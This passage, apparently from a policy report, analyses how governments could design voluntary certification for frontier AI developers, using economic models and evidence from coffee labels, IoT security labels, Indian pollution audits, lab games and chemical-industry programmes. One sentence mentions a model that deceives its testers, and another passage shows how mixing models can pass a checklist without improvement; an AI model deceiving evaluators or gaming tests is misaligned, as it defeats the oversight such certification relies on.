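Real companies also value the same benefit differently. Say the first company sells mainly to governments, so certification brings it $6, while the second sells a consumer app and gains only $1. The first joins whatever the second does. The second knows this, so it stays out and keeps $100, while the first does all the work and ends up with $90. A premium in public purchasing may therefore bring in government suppliers while consumer companies free-ride.

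With ten companies, even a benefit large enough to make joining worthwhile may not by itself bring enough of them into the regime. Suppose each member receives $5 if the group meets the target.

| Number of members | Cost to each member | Does a benefit of $5 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $25.00 | No |
| 5 | $16.00 | No |
| 8 | $6.25 | No |
| 9 | $4.94 | Yes |
| 10 | $4.00 | Yes |

A group of four is still stable, since a fifth member would pay $16 to gain $5. But a group of ten is also stable. The regulator can move companies from the smaller group to the larger one with a *minimum participation rule*, under which the agreement starts only when, say, eight companies have signed. Each of the eight knows that the tax will be imposed if it refuses. Once those eight have joined, the ninth and tenth gain by joining too. Without such a rule, the benefit would have to exceed $25 per company to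 rule out the small groups.

*The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion for industries with a few competing companies. In its model, cutting pollution lowers members' expected costs, for instance because they avoid regulation or share technical knowledge. Outsiders receive a fraction β of this benefit. If β is 1, outsiders gain as much as members and nobody joins, unless the regulator sets a target for the whole industry, as in Dawson and Segerson's model. If β is below 1 and enough companies join at the start, the rest follow.

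The number of members needed depends heavily on β, the share of the benefit that outsiders receive. Members have lower production costs than outsiders only when there are more than δ/(1 − β) of them, where δ is the cost of taking part as a fraction of the benefit that a member's own effort creates. With δ at 0.6, this threshold is 3 when outsiders receive 80% of the benefit, 6 when they receive 90% and 12 when they receive 95%. The number needed for joining to be profitable is at least as high, because members also pay for the pollution cuts. At 90%, an industry with five frontier developers would be too small, and its government would have to reserve more of the benefit for members, as Britain did when it cut its climate levy by 80% for companies that signed agreements.

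Minimum participation rules are common in agreements between countries. Brau and Carraro cite a count that found them in 120 of 122 environmental treaties, but they knew of no equivalent in agreements with companies. Such a rule may suit frontier AI, where a government could name the few developers whose signatures it needs.

Exclusive benefits can also give members a reason to keep rivals out. A member's cost advantage is worth most while some of its rivals lack it, so members may earn more when only some companies join than when all do. Brau and Carraro therefore recommend that the regulator keep membership open to any company that meets the terms. They mention a French packaging-waste scheme that reserved some advantages for its original members until the European Commission's competition department stopped that clause from applying. A group of large AI developers that wrote its own certification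 standard would be similarly tempted to make it hard for newcomers to pass.

### Clubs of companies and clubs of countries

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe voluntary programmes as clubs. Members share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use, and one member's use of it does not diminish it for the others. To succeed, a club must attract enough companies (the participation condition) and get them to follow its rules (the compliance condition). Potoski and Prakash argue that outside audits, published audit results and penalties all help to keep members compliant.

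In their account, the benefit b depends on how other members behave, rather than staying fixed. If one member cheats and a scandal follows, buyers may trust the label less, which would shrink every member's benefit. In the two-company example, a fall in b from 6 to 3 would make one company leave. Honest members therefore have a reason to want strict audits of their rivals.

Certification can also harm the companies that stay outside, even if the government doesn't punish them. González (2011) studies a regulator that can't tell clean companies from dirty ones and so taxes them all at the same rate. A company can pay for certification to prove that it is clean and receive a rebate. Each company that certifies leaves the uncertified group dirtier on average, which gives the next-cleanest company a reason to certify too.

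Suppose four companies cause harm worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. A regulator that knows only the average taxes each of them 2.5. For a fee of 0.8, a company can be certified and taxed on its actual harm instead. The cleanest company does this and saves 1.5 in tax. The average harm of the others is now 3, so the second company, which would not have certified before, does so to save 1 in tax. The third would save only 0.5 and does not certify. The second company ends up paying 2.8 in tax and fees, more than the 2.5 it paid before the programme existed.

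The four companies still pay 10 in tax in total, and they have spent 1.6 on certificates. If none of them has become cleaner, the 1.6 is wasted. González concludes that a voluntary agreement can be bad, because each company decides for itself and ignores the effect on the others. Similarly, a high number of certified AI developers would be poor evidence of success if they had all met the standard before it was written.

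Governments can form clubs as well. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated 15 regions with tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable agreements reduced emissions very little. With modest tariffs, a large club was stable for carbon prices of up to about $50 a tonne.

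To get a country to join, the tariff has to cost it more than membership would. Suppose a country sells $200 billion of goods a year to the club and would spend $4 billion a year on the club's carbon price. If its exporters bore the whole tariff, a 1% tariff would cost the country $2 billion a year and it would stay out, while a 3% tariff would cost $6 billion and it would join. If a higher carbon price raised the cost of membership to $16 billion, the tariff would have to exceed 8%. These sums leave out retaliation, which could make a high tariff expensive for the members too.

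The penalty in Nordhaus's proposal falls on all of an outsider's exports, including goods that have nothing to do with carbon, so even a low rate gives outsiders a strong reason to join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had already used narrower trade restrictions against outsiders. If a group of governments applied the same market access condition together, it would similarly be harder for an AI developer to refuse, since the developer might give up one country's market but not all of them.

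### When a government may withdraw the benefit

A company that pays to join today has to trust that the benefit will still exist in later years. Let K be the cost it must sink at the start, g the yearly net gain from membership, r the yearly interest rate and h the chance each year that the government withdraws the benefit for good. The company joins only if:

g/(r + h) > K

The risk that the benefit will be withdrawn has the same effect as a higher interest rate, because it makes each later year's gain less certain. Suppose the yearly gain g is 10, the upfront cost of joining K is 60 and the interest rate r is 10%. If the benefit is permanent, membership is worth 10/0.10 = 100, so the company joins. If the benefit has a 10% chance of being withdrawn each year, membership is worth 10/(0.10 + 0.10) = 50, so the company refuses. The highest risk it will accept is about 6.7% a year.

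A government that can't lower this risk has other ways to persuade the company. It could pay slightly more than 10 towards the initial cost, since a later government can't easily take back money already spent. It could sign a ten-year contract, whose yearly payments of 10 are worth about 61 today. Or it could promise compensation of more than 20 if it ever withdraws the benefit. The contract and the compensation help only if the company trusts the courts to enforce them.

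The risk applies only to costs that a company can't recover. A developer that rebuilds its data centres to meet a security standard can't undo that spending, but one that pays for a separate audit of each new model can stop when the benefit stops. Regimes that need large early investments therefore depend most on a government's reputation for keeping promises. A promise not to legislate also depends on that reputation, because a company that joined to avoid a law loses part of its reward if the law passes anyway.

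*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses a related problem between private companies. An AI agent that shops or books travel for its user has to work inside accounts on other companies' platforms. If a platform can block the agent at any time, it can wait until the developer has adapted the agent to the platform and then demand a share of the profit. Developers foresee this, so they invest too little. If the platform can never block an agent, developers take too little care over security and privacy.

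Zhang and Xu propose certification that protects access. The platform may not refuse an agent that meets the standard merely because it is automated, but it may still exclude one that fails. A government can make the same distinction. Members need to know that they will keep their contracts if they comply and lose them if they cheat. In an honest company's calculation, h then includes only the withdrawal of contracts for reasons other than cheating, such as a change of policy.

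### Designs made for AI

Bornstein and colleagues designed an incentive scheme specifically for AI developers that turns their rivalry to the regulator's advantage. The regulator blocks models below a minimum level of compliance and gives a prize to the more compliant model in each random pair. The scheme is an *all-pay auction*, in which the losers also pay their bids. A developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model compliant, which it can't recover if a rival wins the prize.

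A developer's best bid depends on what the prize is worth to it, v, and on F(z), the share of its rivals that value the prize at less than z. On top of the cost of the minimum standard, it should spend:

v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

Suppose the developers' values for the prize are spread evenly between zero and €50 million, and all of them meet the minimum. A developer that values the prize at €30 million outbids 60% of its rivals, so the prize is worth €18 million to it on average. Under the formula, it should spend €9 million extra. If it spent less, it would lose the prize too often, and if it spent more, the extra spending would cost more than the added chance of winning is worth. A developer that values the prize at €50 million should spend €25 million extra.

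The prize that raised participation in the simulations also led developers to spend up to 20% more on compliance than under a simple minimum standard. Random pairing can be unfair, because the second-best model wins nothing if it is paired with the best one. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times and dividing the prize in proportion to wins, or paying each developer according to its rank. They do not model the possibility that a prize for relative performance discourages cooperation, since a developer that shares a useful safety method helps its rivals to beat it.

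The regulator must reduce compliance to one number. If it cares about security, bias and dangerous capabilities, it has to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of another. It must also test models on data similar to the developers' own, and a higher score must always cost more to reach. Bornstein and colleagues checked this assumption about cost with image classifiers. As they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. That supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, which more data is known to improve. Nobody has an equally simple way to protect against a model that deceives its testers.

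Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can get compliant companies to enter a market and noncompliant ones to stay out by choice. In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the provider can earn based on how its system performs in tests. The regulator never inspects the model's inner workings.

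One of their experiments uses a fee of 15 and a maximum payout of 250. The simplest licence with those figures pays 250 if the system passes a test and nothing if it fails. If the test passes non-compliant systems at most 6% of the time, their providers can expect a payout of at most 15 (6% of 250), so they can't expect to profit after paying the fee. A compliant provider with an 80% chance of passing expects 200, so it buys the licence. Each provider's decision whether to buy reveals what it knows about its system, so the scheme doesn't depend on providers telling the truth.

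Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu can separate the two groups perfectly only if the set of failing test results is closed, meaning it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning any random mixture of failing results also fails. Mathematicians call such a set of probability distributions a *credal set*.

Common rules violate this condition. For example, a rule might require a system to answer at least 80% of questions correctly in both English and French. If one model scores 95% in English and 70% in French, and another scores the reverse, both fail. But a provider that sends each question to one of the two at random scores 82.5% in both languages and passes, without improving either model. If the regulator bans such mixtures, it also turns away an honest provider whose single model scores 82.5% in both, because the test results look the same.

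A checklist usually has this defect, since a system that fails any one item fails overall. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the requirements with a weighted average, which avoids the problem but lets a strong result in one language hide a weak result in the other. That could be a serious problem for AI safety, because a model that is very good at refusing to help with cyberattacks may still help with biological weapons.

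The scheme also requires the regulator to collect enough test results to tell the two groups apart, which is difficult if the dangerous behaviour is rare. The regulator must control what a provider earns, and set the fee high enough to deter bad systems without exceeding what good ones can earn. Some requirements, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, cannot be checked from the model's answers. Singh and colleagues also assume that one provider's result does not depend on what the others do, so their licences do not account for a developer that enters the market because a rival has.

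## Experiments: what buyers pay for certified products, and when auditors tell the truth

The models above treat the market premium and the chance of catching a cheat as known numbers. Researchers have measured both in experiments, with shoppers and factories in place of AI developers. They have also used laboratory games to test whether people choose to join a group that can punish them.

### What shoppers pay for a Fair Trade label

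A Fair Trade label on coffee means that an outside body has checked the growers' working conditions and the price they receive. Shoppers can't judge either from the taste, just as chatbot users can't see whether the developer ran its safety tests.

In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira report two experiments from 2008 and 2009 in 26 stores of a large American grocery chain. In the first, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins of two popular coffees that were already certified. The other stores used a label of the same size and colour that showed only the supplier's brand. After four weeks the stores swapped labels. Prices stayed the same, and sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher under the Fair Trade label.

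In the second experiment, stores raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound, with a sign that linked the increase to Fair Trade. The revenue figures below follow from the changes in price and quantity.

| Coffee | Usual price | Test price | Change in quantity sold | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 | $12.99 | +2% | about +11% |
| A cheaper blend | $10.99 | $11.99 | −30% | about −24% |

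The 2% rise in sales is too small to distinguish from zero, and the data are also consistent with a fall of up to about 13%. Even a 13% fall would be mild compared with unlabelled coffee, where the same price rise would have cut sales by about a third, judging by past sales. That estimate relies on temporary discounts, and shoppers may react differently to price increases.

Buyers of the blend could easily switch to an uncertified Colombian coffee that still cost $10.99. Sales of the Colombian coffee rose by about 16%, though this estimate is imprecise. A certified AI developer could lose customers in the same way if an uncertified rival sold a similar model for less.

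People pay less in shops than they say they would in surveys. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least $1 a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee. Yet a few years later Fair Trade had slightly over 3% of the retail coffee market. A $1 price increase also cut the blend's sales by almost a third.

The stores were also a favourable place to test the label. Their neighbourhoods were richer than average for the region, and 90% of surveyed shoppers knew what the label meant, while national surveys found that only 23% to 39% of Americans recognised it. But the experiments took place during a deep recession, when shoppers were probably more careful with money. The experiments did not measure how much of the shoppers' money coffee growers kept.

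### What buyers pay for a security label

Connected devices are closer to AI products. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked 180 Americans to choose between versions of a $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. They designed the choices so that participants would expect to lose money if they exaggerated how much they valued security and privacy. For example, a participant might choose between a $35 coupon for a speaker that never receives security updates and a $20 coupon for the same speaker with automatic updates. Anyone who picked the second gave up $15 for the updates. Participants expected the researchers to draw one of their choices at random and honour it. But the device did not exist, and the researchers paid everyone a $10 bonus and explained the deception afterwards.

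The first 130 participants put a value on single improvements. They would pay about $12 more for automatic updates than for no updates, a fifth of the device's price. They considered multifactor authentication safer than just a password but would not pay extra for it, mainly because they found it inconvenient. Buyers might also be reluctant to pay extra for an AI safeguard that slows a product down or blocks harmless requests.

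The other 50 participants compared speakers with complete labels:

| Speaker | Compared with | Difference in what participants would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Label showing strong protection | Label showing weak protection | $38 more |
| Label showing strong protection | No security information | $34 more |
| Label showing weak protection | No security information | $23 less |

A manufacturer with weak security would therefore do better to show no label. Fifteen of the 50 participants said they assumed an unlabelled device was about as safe as others on the market. This weakens a mechanism in González's model, where certification spreads because the regulator thinks worse of the companies that remain uncertified. If buyers keep assuming that an uncertified product is average, poor performers have little reason to join. Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommend compulsory labels for this reason. *The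 impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* found a similar pattern in an experiment that varied labels, functions and prices, with participants choosing labelled devices more often unless the label implied weak security.

A premium of $34 would soon pay for the label itself. Emami-Naeini and colleagues cite one estimate that labelling costs a company between $4,000 and $700,000, and sales of about 21,000 devices would cover even the highest figure. Better security would cost extra, however, and the real premium is probably smaller, because the researchers selected people interested in buying such a device and, for the complete labels, analysed only those who understood every term. In the first group, more than half misread "identifiable" cloud storage, and many of them thought it meant that only the owner could log in. Shoppers in a store would also have many other features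 to compare.

Hypothetical questions may still be a good way to find out which features people prefer. An earlier survey by the same researchers, *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*, asked 1,371 people how security and privacy features would affect their willingness to buy a device. The later coupon study found similar preferences. The amounts people would pay are less certain. In interviews, people had said they would pay 10% to 30% extra for security information, and the $12 premium falls within that range. But the researchers had used the same range to set the prices they offered, which may have influenced the answers.

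Of these products, the smart speaker is the closest to a consumer AI service because it has a voice assistant. However, many people use chatbots for free, so companies cannot raise the price for these users when a chatbot is certified. A certificate for a free chatbot could earn money only by attracting more users or persuading some of them to subscribe.

None of these experiments included business buyers, who have different reasons to pay. A bank can calculate what a failure would cost it. If an insecure AI service had a 1% chance of causing a $20 million loss, and certification halved that chance, the certificate would be worth $100,000 to the bank. The bank might also need a certified supplier to satisfy its own regulator or insurer. Businesses could therefore pay a larger and steadier premium than consumers, but a large buyer can also test a model itself and ignore the certificate.

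### When a company chooses its own auditor

A certificate is worth paying for only if the auditor tells the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories around the state's two largest cities and randomly assigned about half of them to a different system for two years. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a sample of factories in both groups.

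Under the old system, auditors invented many of their results. For one air pollutant, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The fees help to explain why. A factory paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of most factories would have cost more. Some auditors probably never took the measurements. The rules already set severe penalties for false reports and barred an auditor from checking the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the regulator hardly reviewed the reports.

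The new system changed four things:

| Change | How it worked | Why it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers picked each factory's auditor | A factory could no longer look for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one |
| Central payment | Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund | The fee covered the work and did not depend on the result |
| Re-checks | Engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks | An auditor who invented a reading risked discovery |
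| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Careful measurement paid better than guesswork |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at factories in the new system, where their incentives were different but their skills and equipment were the same.

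The results give a rough idea of how much letting companies choose their auditors weakens detection. Under the old system, about 44 of every 100 true readings broke the limit, but auditors reported only about 16 of these violations, or 35%. Under the new system, they reported about 33 of 38, or 86%. In the first model above, with a 6% chance of a mistaken penalty, that improvement would cut the smallest penalty that deters cheating from about €1.55 billion to €0.56 billion. This assumes that the regulator punishes every violation an auditor reports.

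Factories in the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. According to Duflo and colleagues, the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so a factory slightly above it had little reason to improve.

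Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on each other. Without re-checks, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because factories would keep hiring lenient auditors. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

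A market premium makes the problem worse, because it gives companies more to gain from a lenient auditor. Suppose a certificate would bring an AI developer $50 million in profit, and an honest auditor has a 30% chance of refusing it. The developer can expect to gain $15 million by finding an auditor who always approves, far more than the $1 million an audit might cost. The auditor is also under pressure, since an audit company with five large clients could lose a fifth of its income by failing one. The same concern applies to any auditors that companies hire under the White House accord of September 2026.

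A certification body could copy the Gujarat reforms by collecting fees from its members, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would be harder in AI. A developer would have to reveal its secrets to auditors it had not chosen, and there may be too few qualified auditors to assign at random. The second team would also have no physical measurement to repeat, such as the pollution from a chimney. Two honest teams might disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so an auditor paid for accuracy could lose money for finding something the other team had missed.

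The Gujarat regulator was also unusually forceful. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories at least once. A voluntary regime that can only withdraw a certificate might get less improvement from equally honest audits.

### Who joins a group that can punish its members

In a 2006 laboratory experiment with 84 people in seven sets of twelve, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach studied the decision to join a group with sanctions. In each of 30 rounds, every player first chose between that group and one without sanctions. Players then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their group's fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members.

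If all twelve players joined one group and contributed everything, each would finish this stage with 32 tokens. A player who contributed nothing while the other eleven gave everything would finish with 49. In the group with sanctions, members could see what everyone had contributed and respond using a second allowance of 20 tokens. Each token they spent could take three from another member or give one to another member as a reward. If the other eleven members together spent six tokens on punishment, about half a token each, the free rider would lose 18, slightly more than it had gained by contributing nothing.

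Only 37% of players chose the group with sanctions in the first round. For the first few rounds, its members earned about 37 tokens a round, compared with 43 in the other group. Players could see both groups' results after each round. Contributions under sanctions rose, and after the fifth round members earned about 47 tokens a round while outsiders earned 41. In the last round, 93% of players chose sanctions. The original abstract, quoted in *Punish or Perish?* (Giberson, 2006), describes the "entire population" as moving, but six of the 84 players were outside the group in the last round.

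In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions in the first round | Chose sanctions in the last round | Members' average earnings in the last round | Outsiders' average earnings in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
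| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |

Five laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues set in advance for a successful replication. In Oxford and Warsaw, members did not earn significantly more than outsiders in the last round. Oxford had the smallest gain from membership and the fewest members, as the participation condition predicts, although one laboratory is weak evidence.

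In every laboratory, members earned less than outsiders at first. A public contract could cover this early loss for companies that join a new regime. Players could afford to try a group because a bad round cost them a few tokens and they could switch groups in the next one, whereas a developer can't recover some of the costs of joining.

Conditions in the game were also unusually favorable to sanctions. Members saw exactly what everyone had contributed, so they needed no auditors. Outsiders received nothing from the members' fund, whereas in AI, free riders would share some of the benefit.

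In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl examined institutions that may govern only some of the players. In their theory, as in Dawson and Segerson's model of voluntary agreements, such an institution can be stable. Players in their experiment did not always succeed in forming institutions, but when they did, cooperation and the group's welfare increased. The 2006 working paper of the same title concluded that players followed behavioural principles that standard theory leaves out. A model that considers only each company's profit may therefore wrongly predict which companies will join.

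### Why a few large companies are hard to study

Random assignment works by averaging over many cases, such as hundreds of factories, but there are only a few frontier developers. Suppose a government picked three of six developers at random, offered them contracts for joining a regime, and exactly those three joined. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so if the same three would have joined anyway, the draw would still have picked them one time in 20. A less exact match would be weaker evidence that the offers worked.

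The companies would also affect each other. If one developer joined, membership might become more or less valuable to its rivals, including those that received no offer, so the two groups would no longer be separate. A large developer can also lobby to change the rules or threaten to leave a country, whereas the players in the laboratory had to accept the game as it was.

Researchers could learn more from individual models, because even a few developers release many of them, as GovAI's count shows. A certification body could randomly choose which releases a second team re-tests. It could then compare the first auditors' reports when they know a re-test is likely with their reports when one is unlikely. That would measure whether auditors tell the truth, but not whether a developer would have joined without a contract.

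## Records of other industries: price premiums and public purchasing

The coffee experiments measured what shoppers pay in the shop. Trade records show how much of that money reaches certified producers. They also show which companies choose to be certified, which an experiment can't show if it assigns labels at random.

### Fair Trade coffee: how new members used up the premium

Fair Trade guarantees growers a minimum price. According to *The Economics of Fair Trade* (2022), this price is meant to cover the average cost of sustainable production, and buyers pay it whenever the world price is lower. They also pay a "social premium" for community projects, which was 5 cents a pound until June 2007 and then 10 cents until 2011. To sell on these terms, growers must belong to a cooperative that meets rules on farm size, elections and record-keeping. Since 2004 the cooperatives have paid for their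 own yearly inspections.

*Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015) examines what growers gained from Fair Trade, using the records of a Central American association that buys coffee from about 100 cooperatives a year. The records cover 11,602 deliveries and 3,764 sales between 1997 and 2009. The association often sold part of a delivery with the Fair Trade label and part without, so the researchers could compare prices for identical beans. A simple comparison of prices could mislead, because the coffee sold as Fair Trade might also be better coffee.

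The label raised the price of coffee more when world prices were low. In 2001, when a delivery was sold partly with the label and partly without, the labelled part earned about 61 cents a pound more. From 2006 to 2008, when world prices were high, it earned only 3 to 9 cents more.

However, the association never sold more than 28% of its coffee as Fair Trade in any year, although all of it was certified. Let s be the share of certified coffee that sells as Fair Trade, ρ the social premium, p_f the minimum price, p the world price and c the cost of certification, with all amounts per pound. The gain per certified pound is:

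s × (ρ + max(0, p_f − p)) − c

Suppose the world price is above the minimum, so the social premium of 10 cents is the only extra payment, and certification costs 3 cents. Growers gain if they sell more than 30% of their coffee as Fair Trade. Any cooperative that meets the standard may join, however little Fair Trade coffee buyers want, so a gain attracts more growers until the share falls to 30% and the gain disappears. Small growers who could meet the standard produced about seven times as much coffee as Fair Trade buyers wanted, so enough of them could join to bring the share down that far.

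The records fit this account. The share of certified coffee that the association could sell as Fair Trade fell when the premium rose, and was only 13% at the peak of the coffee crisis in the early 2000s. The premium was then about 60 cents per pound sold as Fair Trade, but it averaged only about 10 cents per pound across all certified coffee.

| Period | Average premium per certified pound | Average gain after certification costs |
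|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 4.4 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 2005–2009 | 1.8 cents | −1.2 cents |

Over the whole period, the association received an average of 115.0 cents a pound. It would have received 110.7 cents without Fair Trade and 135.4 cents if it had sold everything at the Fair Trade price, so it got about a sixth of the possible gain. De Janvry and colleagues estimated the benefit to a typical Guatemalan grower at $20 to $50 a year. The local certifiers earned a fee for each certification, which gave them a reason to certify more coffee than anyone would buy.

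Membership may still have been worthwhile despite the losses after 2005, because a guaranteed minimum price works like insurance against the next crash. The World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms' Performance* summarises a 2022 study of Costa Rican coffee mills by Dragusanu and colleagues, which linked certification to higher revenues, particularly when world prices were low. But AI has no obvious counterpart to this insurance.

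Free entry also weakens the incentive to keep the rules. If new members keep joining until certification brings no extra profit, a member caught cheating has no future profit from certification to lose, so Shapiro's premium no longer deters cheating.

A harder standard can limit entry, but growers still have to afford it. The same Central American association sold all its organic coffee as Fair Trade, although organic coffee was only 2–4% of its sales. In Ethiopia, however, research reviewed by the World Bank found that organic certification lowered growers' coffee income, mainly because their yields fell.

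### What companies gain from ISO 9001

ISO 9001 is an international standard for managing quality. A company writes down its procedures, keeps records and corrects its mistakes, and an outside auditor checks that it does so. The certificate covers how the company works and doesn't guarantee that its products are good. It is therefore more like an audit of an AI developer's safety procedures than a test of its models.

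Well-run companies may be more likely to apply for ISO 9001 certification. To allow for this, Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared Californian companies that adopted the standard with similar companies that didn't. They used each company's sales, payroll, workforce, injury record, industry and region to estimate its chance of adopting the standard in a given year. They then paired each adopter with a non-adopter whose estimated chance was about the same.

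This produced 471 pairs for the main comparison. Before adoption, typical yearly sales were about $2.9 million for the adopters and $2.8 million for their partners, and both groups had grown by about 20% over the previous two years. The match wasn't perfect, since injury costs had been rising among the adopters but not among their partners.

After adoption, the certified companies had higher sales than the companies they were matched with. Their payrolls grew 17.7% more and their yearly wages 7.5% more, according to the World Bank's summary. They were also much less likely to close, at about a twentieth of the rate of similar companies in one of Levine and Toffel's estimates.

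That is a surprisingly large effect for a set of management procedures. An owner who expects to close next year probably won't pay for an audit, which would exaggerate the certificate's apparent effect. Levine and Toffel looked for signs of financial trouble and found that certified and uncertified companies had nearly identical credit ratings and payment records. But these records may miss trouble that a manager sees before creditors do, such as a big customer about to leave.

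Javorcik and Sawada, in *The ISO 9000 Certification*, found similar benefits in Slovenia. They also matched companies, then compared how each group changed over time. Certification raised sales, exports, employment and, after a delay, profits. Of the 28 studies of various standards in the World Bank review, all 12 that measured sales found an increase, as did 13 of the 16 that measured profits. None of the 28 assigned certification at random, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

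Among Spanish food companies, an environmental certificate increased sales but not profits, probably because of the cost of obtaining and keeping it. American companies that adopted ISO 9000 early improved their profitability more than those that adopted it late. A certificate helps a company stand out while few of its rivals have one, so an AI developer that waits for its rivals to join may miss the premium.

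### When the wrong companies join

Certified companies can differ from others before certification has any effect, because of which companies applied and which the certifier accepted. Economists call this *selection*. It seems to favour good companies for ISO 9001, whose Californian adopters had above-average productivity before they adopted it. Selection can favour bad companies when the certifier is lax, since those with something to hide may gain the most from looking respectable.

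American chemical manufacturers started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the trade association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

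They examined the toxic emissions of 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, then compared each facility with others of its size and type. Large companies and well-known brands were more likely to be members, presumably because they had more reputation to protect. Companies that polluted more than was normal for their part of the industry were also more likely to be members.

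Members then cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Some estimates found that they cut it more slowly, but the difference could not be distinguished from chance once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have advertised a large improvement that the programme did not cause. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

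King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, which could pass its findings to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown, a penalty that the chemical companies did not face.

The chemical association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either.

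One likely reason is that the standard required little. The trade magazine Quality Digest reported that 87% of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988 but only 25% did by 2002, because the law had caught up. The original codes also required companies to have a waste-reduction programme but set no target for the reduction. An auditor can confirm that such a programme exists even if waste hasn't fallen. An AI certificate that required developers to have a safety policy, regardless of its content, would have the same weakness.

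Website privacy seals are an even clearer case of bad companies seeking a badge. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

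| | Sites with the seal | Sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

A badge is evidence that a company is trustworthy only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. The opposite was true in Edelman's data, where about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. The result held when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address, which have more ways to fail the tests.

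None of the 28 sites that had received the seal by January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, but 3.4% of those on the January 2006 list did. Edelman suggests that consumers learn slowly, so well-behaved early members build a reputation that worse companies can later exploit.

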